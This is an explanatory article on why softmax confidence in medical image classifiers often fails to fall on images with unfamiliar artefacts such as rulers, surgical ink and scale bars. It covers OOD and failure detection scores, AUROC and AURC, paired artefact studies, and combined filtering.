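# Why unfamiliar artefacts can make an image classifier more confident

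## What is a classifier's confidence, and why is it expected to fall on unfamiliar images?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A dermatology classifier, for instance, takes a photograph of a mole and returns a diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on a large set of labelled pictures adjusts the network's weights, the numerical settings used in those steps. Each prediction comes with a number between 0 and 1 that people usually read as the classifier's confidence.

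A clinic can use confidence as a simple safety check by accepting the software's answer when confidence is high and sending the other pictures to a doctor. This helps only if confidence drops on pictures the software is unfit to judge, most obviously those unlike its training data. Rulers, ink marks and burned-in text are a difficult case. They are artefacts, things in the image that are not part of what is being diagnosed, and clinicians add them for other purposes.

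### From pixels to a percentage

An image classifier might sort colour photographs of skin lesions into three classes: melanoma, nevus (an ordinary mole) and seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless, waxy growth). A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Early layers respond to generic patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to patterns that help to tell the classes apart. The last hidden layer holds a list of activations, z, with one number per feature. In the simplest case, the number is large when the feature's pattern is in the picture and zero when it is not. Real networks have many unnamed features, but a toy network can have three named ones, with these activations for one photograph: irregular edge 2, even pigment 1 and waxy surface 0.

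For each class, the output layer computes a weighted sum of the activations. This raw score is the logit. Let the weights for melanoma be 2, 0 and −1, those for nevus −0.5, 2 and −1, and those for keratosis 0, 0 and 2. The logits are then 4, 1 and 0. (Real networks also add a constant for each class, which the example leaves out.) A function called the softmax turns the logits ℓ into probabilities p by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

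pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, so the photograph gets 93.6% for melanoma, 4.7% for nevus and 1.7% for keratosis. The largest of these, 0.936, is the softmax confidence, also called maximum class probability (MCP) or maximum softmax probability (MSP).

The three probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same 93.6%, although each is ten points lower. The softmax compares the known classes with one another and has no option for "none of these". Given a photograph of a teacup, the network will divide 100% among three skin conditions, with at least a third going to one of them. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, attributed much of networks' trouble with unknown objects to this closed list and proposed an output layer with an extra "unknown" class.

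In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that softmax confidence measures uncertainty about which known label fits an image. Uncertainty about whether any known label fits is a different quantity, and ordinary training does not tie the two together. A network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs.

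### What counts as unfamiliar

Data unlike the training data are usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as in-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y is the same as in training, and as OOD when it differs. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(Y|X), does not. The images look different but still belong to the model's classes, as when a nevus is photographed with a new camera. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the model's classes, as with the teacup or a skin disease missing from the list.

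*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) includes imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group among the covariates of medical images. An image shows covariate shift if at least one of its covariates differs from that of every training image. A ruler in the image fits this definition if no training image had one, and Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) treat it as covariate shift in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*.

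Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag covariate shift, such as a change of camera. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that most work tries to detect only semantic shift, because a good classifier should be able to handle images from a new camera, and flagging them would waste that ability. The paper allows an exception for high-risk uses such as medical image classification, where people may want the model to reject any image that differs from its training data.

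OOD detection means separating OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, while failure detection means separating wrong predictions from right ones, whether or not the input is OOD. If a photograph contains an unfamiliar ruler but the classifier still gives the correct diagnosis, an OOD detector should flag it and a failure detector should let it pass. A claim that confidence "works" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the task.

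### Four scores and two ways to grade them

A detector reduces each image to one score and compares the score with a threshold. Anthony and Kamnitsas sort the methods that work on an already trained network by where the score comes from. Confidence-based methods use the output layer, and feature-based methods use the hidden layers. (The names vary. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also count a distance between hidden features as "confidence-based".)

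| Score | Formula | Family | Expected on an unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | maxₖ pₖ | confidence-based | lower |
| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | confidence-based | higher |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ) | confidence-based | higher |
| Mahalanobis score | −minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ) | feature-based | lower |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and, for three classes, 1.10 when each has a third. The lesion above has an entropy of 0.27.

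The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), retains the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. For the lesion the energy is −4.07. Subtracting ten from every logit raises the energy to 5.93 but leaves the softmax confidence unchanged. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit (here −4.07 + 4 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.936). Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two terms cancels part of the signal. In their example, a network gives a familiar picture and a street-view house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, which are too close for any sensible threshold to separate. The energies, −11.19 and −7.11, are further apart.

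Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They run the training images through the trained network and compute the average feature vector μₖ for each class. They also compute one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around those averages. A new image's score is minus the squared distance from its features to the nearest class average, after scaling by that variation. A departure of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction where training features have a standard deviation of 2, but 16 where the standard deviation is 0.5.

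Detectors are most commonly measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. When confidence is the score, the AUROC equals the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. If three familiar images have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.80 and 0.60, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Pure guessing gives 50%. If the unfamiliar images instead score 0.97 and 0.92, the familiar image scores higher in only one pair, and the AUROC falls to 17%. An AUROC below 50% means that the unfamiliar images usually score higher. Reversing the score would then give a decent detector, but knowing in advance to reverse it requires a sample of the unfamiliar images, which nobody anticipated.

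AUROC values below 50% do occur. Berger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.9% for softmax confidence when a network trained on everyday objects was tested on images of house numbers. They then trained a network to distinguish lung opacity from pleural effusion on chest X-rays and tested it on X-rays showing fractures and pneumonia. The AUROC was 45.8%. That is an average over three training runs and is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it is better read as a lack of signal than as a reliable reversal.

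FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. If 95 of 100 familiar images score above 0.62, and so do 40 of 80 unfamiliar ones, FPR95 is 50%. The same method can improve FPR95 and AUROC by very different amounts. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, replacing softmax confidence with Liu and colleagues' energy score cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

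### The assumption

Softmax confidence and entropy can detect out-of-distribution inputs only if unfamiliar images make the class probabilities closer to equal, which lowers the maximum probability and raises the entropy. The energy score instead requires lower logits overall. Anthony and Kamnitsas describe it as a common assumption that artefacts "should lead to more uncertain outputs".

The claim that confidence falls on unfamiliar images can be about groups of images or about a single image. For groups, it means that a random familiar image will usually have higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, and the AUROC measures how often this happens. For a single image, it means that adding something unfamiliar will lower the classifier's confidence. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. For example, photographs with rulers might have lower confidence on average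 because they show lesions that are harder to classify, even if the ruler itself raised confidence.

The idea was in circulation by 2015, when Bendale and Boult disputed it. They wrote that "one might hope" for low probabilities across all classes on an unknown input, but thought this happened for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. They pointed to "fooling" images, which are meaningless to humans but which networks classify with high confidence.

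What made the assumption respectable was a set of measurements by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and called their method, five years on, a baseline that was still hard to beat. The method is simply to use the softmax confidence as the score. They tried it on both jobs. For failure detection it separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 97% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 93% on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 87% on photographs in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100). For OOD detection they fed the same networks images from other collections, and also random noise:

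| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Mean confidence on the unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST digits | handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | letters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |

The last column matters as much as the AUROC. A digit classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%, and the noise was detectable only because real digits scored even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel state that softmax probability, viewed in isolation, corresponds poorly to confidence. Their claim was that familiar images, as a group, tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones.

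None of Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests added a foreign object to an otherwise familiar picture. Their closest experiment mixed background noise from places such as airports and restaurants into speech recordings. One speech recogniser's errors more than doubled under the noise, and its softmax confidence distinguished the noisy recordings almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 98% to 100%. Another network had an error rate of 30.4% on distorted speech, against 29.7% on the ordinary test set, and its AUROCs ranged from 68% to 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this weaker detection to the noise disturbing the classification too little to show up in the softmax. So even in the founding paper, confidence depended more on how much an addition disrupted the prediction than on how strange the addition was.

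The softmax has no output for unknown classes, but confidence is still expected to fall on them. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) explains this through the weighted sum of features that produces each logit. A logit is high when many features with positive weights are active. A new kind of object contains fewer of the patterns that those features respond to, so fewer of them activate and the logits fall. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of the known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, and images of the other four classes had about 6. In a second experiment, on larger photographs, the loss of such features accounted for nearly all the variation in the largest logit across 857 images of new objects. Dietterich and Guyer conclude that detectors based on these logits respond mainly to the absence of familiar features,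 and hardly at all to novelty itself.

In the toy network, weaker features produce a flatter output. Halving the lesion's activations to 1, 0.5 and 0 also halves the logits, to 2, 0.5 and 0. The softmax confidence then drops from 93.6% to 73.6%, and the entropy rises from 0.27 to 0.75. If every activation is zero, each class gets a probability of one third.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) give a related explanation in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, where they describe a deep network as a filter that training has tuned to pass only the patterns that distinguish the classes. An input without those patterns tends to produce weak activations, or combinations of activations that match no single class, and in trained networks both tend to lower the confidence. They also report that softmax confidence reaches AUROCs between 75% and 99% across common benchmarks, and that methods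 designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. The assumption that confidence falls on unfamiliar images therefore had decent support as a rule of thumb for whole datasets of such images.

This reasoning doesn't fit a ruler beside a lesion well. If no training photograph contained a ruler, placing one next to the mole in the example makes the new picture OOD, and the classifier's confidence should fall under the assumption. But the lesion's edge, pigment and surface are still visible, so the familiar features need not be missing, and the ruler's lines and contrasts pass through the same feature detectors as the rest of the image. The situation is different if the training photographs did contain rulers, and more often beside one diagnosis than another. Both cases leave open whether confidence rises or falls.

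## Do artefacts in medical images go with the diagnosis, and do classifiers use them?

Doctors are more likely to measure the moles that worry them, because a mole's diameter helps with diagnosis. In photographs used as training data, rulers can therefore appear more often beside melanomas than beside harmless moles, although a ruler has no bearing on whether a mole is cancerous. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature spurious, and they say that a classifier that relies on one has learned a shortcut.

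### How clinical routine ties artefacts to diagnoses

Surgical ink can become a spurious feature in a similar way. Surgeons outline a lesion before they cut it out, and they mostly cut out suspicious ones. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept images with surgical markings in its data and noted a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the thicker, more suspicious-looking melanomas more often.

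A chest drain is a tube that lets air or fluid out from around a lung. Doctors insert it after they have found the problem, so an X-ray with a drain shows a patient whose treatment has already begun. A classifier could do well on such X-rays by recognising the tube, but it would be most useful for undiagnosed patients, who have no drain.

Other artefacts come from equipment or from the way a hospital works. Some dermatoscopes, the magnifiers that dermatologists use to examine skin, leave a black frame or dark corners around the picture. Radiology technologists place a letter on an X-ray to mark the side of the body, sometimes with their own initials. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists scanner-specific artefacts, acquisition protocols and hospital workflows among the possible sources of shortcuts. For example, if a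 cancer centre and a screening clinic use different cameras, a frame from the cancer centre's camera will predict cancer in a dataset that combines their pictures.

Much research on skin classifiers uses the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which contains many artefacts. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* lists rulers, coloured circular markers, gel bubbles, black frames and signs drawn by doctors. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) combined hand-labelled artefacts in 2,000 ISIC images with earlier annotations. Black frames appeared in about 26% of malignant cases and 5% of benign ones. In a collection with equal numbers of malignant and benign cases, 83% of the images with frames would therefore be malignant.

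Ruler marks were more common than frames but much less informative. Their ratio between the classes was about 1.39, against 5 for frames. If the classes were equally common, about 58% of images with rulers would belong to the class where rulers are more frequent, compared with 83% for frames. The direction of the ruler correlation is also unclear, since the same paper cites earlier annotations in which rulers tended to go with benign lesions. Rulers may be associated with cancer in one hospital's photographs but with benign lesions, or with neither class, in another's.

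*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) tested how much diagnostic information remains in a photograph without the lesion. The researchers removed the colours inside the lesion, then its border, and finally any indication of its size. Performance dropped, but the networks still learned to classify the pictures much better than chance after all clinically meaningful information had been removed. The paper attributes this to bias in the dataset, including artefacts. The result is good evidence that the photographs contain usable shortcuts, but it doesn't identify them or show how much a network relies on them when the lesion is also visible.

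### The same lesion with and without the artefact

Lesions photographed with rulers may differ from the rest in other ways, so the most convincing studies test the classifier on two images of the same lesion that differ only in the artefact.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes how a group at Heidelberg University tested a neural network approved as a medical device for the European market. The network was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are photographs taken through a dermatoscope. In late 2018 the researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas) with and without marks in gentian violet, a purple surgical ink.

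Two later studies tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial skin-cancer classifier, on pictures edited digitally, which leaves every pixel outside the artefact unchanged. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) pasted six designs of scale bar onto pictures of 130 lesions, with the same split of nevi and melanomas. Scale bars are measuring lines that some manufacturers' devices add to an image. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) added small, medium or large dark corners to pictures of 233 lesions, of which 173 were benign.

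The table gives numbers of lesions, calculated from the published percentages. The AUROC here measures how well the malignancy score ranks malignant lesions above benign ones.

| Artefact | False alarms without it | False alarms with it | AUROC without it | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ink | 17 of 107 | 58 of 107 | 96.9% | 92.2% |
| Scale bars | 13 of 107 | 60 to 107 of 107, for the four harmful designs | 95.3% | 52.0% for the worst design |
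| Large dark corners | 6 of 173 | 21 of 173 | 96.1% | 96.2% |

Ink raised the network's melanoma scores enough to more than triple the false alarms. The network also recognised all 23 melanomas with ink, compared with 22 without it, but a difference of one is too small to count as an improvement. The AUROC fell by less than five points because most melanomas still scored higher than most nevi.

The Heidelberg group also cropped the ink out of the pictures. Only 3 nevi then caused false alarms, compared with 17 in the unmarked photographs, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. For example, it cut away surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the frame. Comparing marked and unmarked lesions is therefore the fairer way to measure the ink's effect.

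The scale bars had larger and less predictable effects. Two of the six designs caused no significant rise in false alarms, but with the worst design the software called all 107 nevi malignant. The software missed at least one of the 23 melanomas with every design, including that one. Under one of the bars the AUROC was 52%, so whether a lesion was a melanoma or a nevus had almost no influence on how the software ranked the pictures.

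Dark corners had much less effect, and small and medium ones made little difference. Large ones raised malignancy scores enough to add 15 false alarms, but the AUROC did not change because the ranking of the scores stayed much the same. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the extra false alarms.

These results are strong for the products tested, but the three studies are not fully independent, since the two from 2021 share several authors and tested the same software. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* provides some support from outside the group. It reports that inserting black frames into pictures its own network had classified as benign switched almost all the predictions to malignant. Frames were also the artefact most strongly associated with malignancy in the paper's counts, which is consistent with the network having learned the correlation.

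The cause of the effect is less certain for the commercial software. The ink study raises the possibility that markings were more common on melanomas in the training images. Testing a finished network can show that ink changes the score, but not how training produced that response. The uneven results for scale bars are hard to explain for the same reason. One harmful design may have appeared with melanomas in training, while another may have been new to the software but resembled something it had learned to associate with cancer.

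### When a higher malignancy score means higher confidence

A higher malignancy score does not always mean higher confidence. If the score s is a probability of malignancy, the confidence of a two-class classifier is the larger of s and 1 − s, which is lowest at s = 0.5 and rises as s moves towards 0 or 1.

If a classifier gives a nevus a malignancy score of 0.10, it is 90% confident that the nevus is benign. If ink raises the score to 0.40, confidence drops to 60%, and a clinic that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would catch this one. At 0.70 the prediction changes to malignant, which is wrong, but the classifier's 70% confidence is still lower than it was without the ink. At 0.97 the prediction is still wrong, and the classifier is more confident than it was without the ink. An artefact that flips a prediction from benign to malignant raises confidence only if the new score is greater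 than one minus the old score.

If the classifier already predicts malignant, any rise in the malignancy score makes it more confident, whether the lesion is a melanoma or a misclassified nevus. The false alarms in the paired studies show that many scores crossed the decision threshold, but not how many ended up far enough above it to look certain.

Artefacts that go with benign lesions lower the malignancy score instead. If the classifier already classifies the lesion as benign, this raises its confidence. On a melanoma, such an artefact could turn an uncertain "malignant" at 0.60 into a confident "benign" at 0.05. In a clinic this would be a worse mistake than a false alarm, because the patient might go home untreated.

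### Rulers, chest drains and X-ray labels

In the most repeated story, a network meant to diagnose malignant skin lesions turned out to be looking for rulers, as Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* retells it. Writers usually trace the story to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page reply to two letters about such software. The story comes without paired photographs or a count of changed decisions, so it is best treated as an anecdote. The scale-bar experiment is much better evidence that a measuring line can sway a skin classifier, though it also shows that some measuring lines don't.

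Chest drains are harder to test. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites them as a known shortcut, along with text markers on X-rays and surgical ink on skin, but a researcher can't insert a drain into a patient just to take a second X-ray. One alternative is to compare a classifier's accuracy on patients with and without drains. Higher accuracy with drains could mean that the classifier looks for the tube, or more simply that patients who needed a drain had more severe and more visible disease. A gap in average accuracy also doesn't measure how much the drain changed the score of any one X-ray. Editing the drain out of an image would give two versions that differ only in the drain, provided the edit left no traces.

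The evidence on X-ray labels is similar. Health Imaging's *X-ray markers may skew AI's ability to interpret extremity radiographs* reports a retrospective study by Yi and colleagues of 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands. They trained networks to separate normal from abnormal images and compared three forms of input. They concluded that such networks often focus on the letters for left and right, or on the technologist's initials, and so make their predictions indirectly. This finding about where networks focus makes reliance on labels likely, but it doesn't show how much a label changes the score for a given patient.

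Claims about which parts of an image a network uses usually rest on saliency maps, or heat maps, which colour the pixels calculated to have influenced the output most. Achara and colleagues point out that researchers mostly inspect these maps by eye, one image at a time, and can only recognise shortcuts that are visible to humans. A bright patch over a label suggests that the network responds to the label, but the decision might not change if someone covered the label up. In the Heidelberg ink study, heat maps linked the markings to the false alarms, but the researchers also had photographs of the same nevi without ink, which would have been convincing on their own.

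### Do current models still take these shortcuts?

The tests of commercial skin software date from 2018 to 2021, and manufacturers may have retrained their products since. Recent work on research models suggests that ordinary training still produces shortcuts when the data contain them. Müller and Berens trained networks on images in which the diagnosis was correlated with some other property. In one dataset, of about 100,000 chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs was correlated with the patient's sex. In another, of retinal scans, they added an artificial cue. They varied the strength of the correlation and found that the networks' reliance on the shortcut depended on it. Training methods designed to counter shortcuts improved classification when the correlation was strong, which implies that ordinary training had left some reliance on the shortcut.

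Achara and colleagues found a similar dependence with a different method. They divided each image into regions and ranked them by importance to a diagnostic network. They then compared this ranking with those of two other networks, one trained to recognise the patient's sex and one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data. The diagnostic network is probably using cues related to sex if its ranking agrees with the sex classifier's in ways that the balanced network's doesn't. The comparison covers a whole set of images and includes a statistical test, so it is more reliable than looking at individual heat maps. On photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the resulting measures varied with how strongly the shortcut and the label were correlated in training.

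The paper acknowledges that this evidence is correlational. It also cites earlier clinical work in which networks often encoded attributes such as age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. Similarly, a ruler could be clearly encoded in a network's hidden layers but have little effect on the diagnosis.

Sex is a property of the patient, not an artefact, so these results apply to rulers and ink only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because ordinary training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, and a black frame is easier to detect than most signs of disease. Neither study tested commercial software, so someone would have to repeat the paired test on a skin-cancer classifier now on sale to learn whether it would still misjudge an inked nevus.

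## What happens when the artefact was never in the training images?

Outsiders can't inspect the photographs used to train a commercial skin classifier, so they can't tell whether a harmful scale bar was common in those photographs or absent from them. Anthony and Kamnitsas avoided this problem in 2024 by training their own networks only on images without the artefact. If a ruler then changes a network's output, the network can't have learned that response from pictures of rulers.

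### Rulers, annotations and edited copies

Anthony and Kamnitsas used two public collections. D7P contains photographs of skin lesions, some with a ruler in view. BreastMNIST contains breast ultrasound images, some with annotations, such as text or measuring marks that an operator adds at the machine. They trained the networks on the images in each collection that had no artefact. They used the remaining 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations as the OOD test sets.

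A lesion beside a ruler still has one of the diagnoses the network was trained to recognise, so each prediction can be right or wrong. The same images can therefore be used to test both OOD detection and failure detection.

Anthony and Kamnitsas removed the artefact from every OOD image by hand, using image processing, to separate its effect from that of the lesion or tissue beside it. These counterfactuals gave them 478 pairs of images, each showing the same lesion or breast tissue with and without the artefact. The Heidelberg group had instead added ink or scale bars to clean images. Adding artefacts lets researchers choose their design and position, while removing them lets researchers test the ones clinicians left in their images.

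Each pair has one of four outcomes, and a rise in confidence has different consequences in each:

| Without the artefact | With the artefact | If the artefact also raises confidence |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | The diagnosis is unharmed, but a confidence threshold will not flag the unfamiliar object |
| right | wrong | The artefact causes an error and helps it past the threshold |
| wrong | right | The network gives the correct answer for a reason unrelated to the disease |
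| wrong | wrong | An existing error becomes harder to catch |

Wrong predictions would worry a doctor most. But a network that is right only because there is a ruler in the image is also unreliable, since the next lesion beside a ruler may have the other diagnosis.

### Finding the ruler and finding the mistake

One of the networks was a ResNet18, a widely used image classifier with 18 layers. On the skin photographs it gave these AUROCs:

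| Score | OOD detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Mahalanobis score | 76.9% | 62.1% |

Softmax confidence was no better than chance for OOD detection, so a clinic could not have relied on low confidence to find photographs with rulers. With 250 photographs of each kind, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the result is too close to 50% to show that confidence was higher on those with rulers.

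The Mahalanobis score did much better, but 76.9% is still modest. If the scores of clean and ruler photographs both followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that accepts 95% of the clean photographs would also accept about 73% of those with rulers, or roughly 180 of the 250. The real curves may have other shapes, but a score at this level would probably miss many rulers at a threshold that a busy clinic could tolerate.

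Its success also depends on the layer at which the distance is measured. Anthony and Kamnitsas used an early layer. They had already disputed the idea of a single best layer in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. The supplement to a later study from the same group, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), found large differences between the layers of a ResNet18 tested on ink marks. The 76.9% figure therefore describes a single score, layer and kind of artefact.

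Anthony and Kamnitsas also compared other methods and starred those whose settings they had tuned on OOD data. A hospital can't do this for an artefact it hasn't anticipated, so the starred results are optimistic estimates of how those methods would perform in use. Softmax confidence has no setting to tune, so a poor choice of setting can't explain its failure to find the rulers.

The two scores swap order in failure detection, but the gap is only 1.9 points. On a set of 250 images with a quarter misclassified, an AUROC near 63% has a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between two AUROCs is usually more precise than that when both are computed on the same images, because their errors tend to be correlated. Even so, this gap is weak evidence that confidence is better at finding mistakes. The wider comparison is stronger evidence, since feature-based methods were typically better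 at OOD detection but worse at separating right from wrong predictions. The second finding held for images with and without the artefact.

The two scores depend on different properties of an image. An ordinary-looking mole on the border between two diagnoses can have features well within the range of the training data but a confidence of only 55%. It passes the Mahalanobis check, while its low confidence is a correct sign that the prediction might be wrong. An easy, harmless mole next to a ruler may fail the Mahalanobis check even though the prediction is correct. Rejecting it counts as a success in OOD detection but as a mistake in failure detection.

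Researchers dispute which of these tests matters more. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that most OOD researchers say they want to catch a classifier's errors but instead test whether a detector can identify outliers. Under covariate shift, what counts as an outlier is subjective. Two hospitals might disagree about whether a ruler makes an image an outlier, but a wrong diagnosis is an error at both. The usual test also rewards a detector for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

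In their benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues tested how well scores from several research fields detected the classifier's errors. The images included wildlife camera photographs, tissue slides, and pictures with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Plain softmax confidence was the best method overall. This agrees with the failure-detection results of Anthony and Kamnitsas, although the benchmark didn't examine foreign objects such as rulers.

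The argument for scoring only errors is strong when the test reveals every error, but weaker when an artefact can produce answers that are correct on the test set and would not be correct elsewhere.

### When a correct prediction should not count as a success

Failure detection doesn't measure what a correct prediction depended on. If a ruler in the image changes a network's diagnosis from wrong to right, the prediction counts as a success, and any rise in confidence makes the confidence score look better.

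In a hypothetical example, a network classifies five photographs with rulers. It is right on three, with confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and wrong on two, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.60. There are six ways to pair a right prediction with a wrong one, and the right prediction has the higher confidence in four of them, so the failure-detection AUROC is 67%. If only predictions that are right both with and without the ruler count as successes, and painting out the ruler in the 0.95 photograph changes the prediction to the wrong diagnosis, that photograph counts as a failure. A success then has the higher confidence in only two of six pairs, and the AUROC falls to 33%.

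The same labels also put the Mahalanobis score at a disadvantage. If it rejects the photograph with 0.95 confidence because of the ruler, the ordinary failure test counts the rejection as a mistake because the prediction was correct, even though sending the photograph to a doctor would have been sensible. Such cases could account for some of the advantage of confidence-based methods in failure detection. How much depends on how many predictions the artefact changed from wrong to right.

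A researcher could use the counterfactual images to check this by recomputing the failure-detection AUROC after relabelling or removing every prediction that is correct only when the artefact is present. If confidence still had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis score, its advantage would be more convincing.

Jaeger and colleagues point out another weakness of this AUROC. It depends on which errors the classifier makes, so a change that makes the classifier less accurate can raise the AUROC. Suppose the network in the example is altered so that it gets the photograph with a confidence of 0.70 wrong, and its confidence on that photograph falls to 0.50. It is now right on two photographs instead of three, but the right prediction has the higher confidence in five of six pairs. The AUROC rises from 67% to 83% because the new error's low confidence makes it easy to spot.

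They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which takes the classifier's accuracy into account. One sorts the n predictions from most to least confident, works out the error rate among the first k, and averages over every k:

AURC = (1/n) Σₖ (errors among the k most confident predictions) / k

A lower AURC is better. For the original five photographs, the error rates are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.30. For the altered network they average 0.39, so the AURC correctly gets worse.

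This weakness does not affect the comparison between softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis score on the ResNet18. Both scores come from the same trained network and neither changes its predictions, so both are evaluated on the same errors. The weakness would affect a comparison between the ruler photographs and their edited copies, because the ruler changes which predictions are wrong. An AUROC that went up with the rulers present could mean only that they had caused some obvious errors. Using AURC would fix that, but it would still count a prediction as correct if the ruler was the only reason for it.

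### Filtering with both scores

Since each score misses cases that the other can catch, Anthony and Kamnitsas also tested filtering images by confidence alone, by the Mahalanobis score alone, and by the two in sequence. They concluded that a medical system should combine a feature-based method with a confidence-based one.

With a fixed threshold for each score, the combined filter accepts an image x only if

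confidence(x) ≥ t₁ and Mahalanobis score(x) ≥ t₂

The order of the checks then doesn't affect which images remain. It can if each check instead rejects a fixed share of the images it receives, because the first check changes the set of images from which the second rejects its share.

The following invented cases use thresholds of 0.70 for confidence and −60 for the Mahalanobis score:

| Photograph | Prediction | Confidence | Mahalanobis score | Combined filter |
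|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear nevus, no ruler | right | 0.97 | −20 | accepts |
| Borderline lesion, no ruler | wrong | 0.58 | −25 | rejects, because of confidence |
| Nevus with a ruler | wrong | 0.96 | −90 | rejects, because of the Mahalanobis score |
| Clear nevus with a ruler | right | 0.98 | −85 | rejects, because of the Mahalanobis score |
| Melanoma that looks like a nevus, no ruler | wrong | 0.98 | −18 | accepts |

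The combined filter catches two errors here, while either score alone would catch only one. It also rejects a correct diagnosis because of a ruler and accepts a dangerous mistake, a missed melanoma in an image that looks ordinary. No pair of thresholds can catch that melanoma without also rejecting the clear nevus that has no ruler, because the nevus is lower on both scores.

Two filters also send more images to a doctor than one. If each threshold rejects 5% of clean images, the pair rejects between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how many images both filters reject. A fair test should compare the combined filter with single filters that reject the same number of images, because otherwise the combination could look better just by being stricter.

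Rejecting every photograph that contains a ruler makes little extra work for doctors in clinics that rarely use rulers. But if staff measure most lesions, even a perfect filter would send most photographs back to the doctors, and retraining the classifier on photographs with rulers would make more sense.

### How far the rulers raised confidence

Anthony and Kamnitsas conclude that artefacts can boost a network's softmax confidence, contrary to the common assumption. The AUROC of 49.3% shows only that photographs with rulers were about as likely to get high confidence as photographs without them, so it doesn't establish a boost by itself. The rulers didn't lower confidence enough to make it useful for detection. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the earlier finding as predictions with a confidence "comparable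 to ID inputs" (ID stands for in-distribution).

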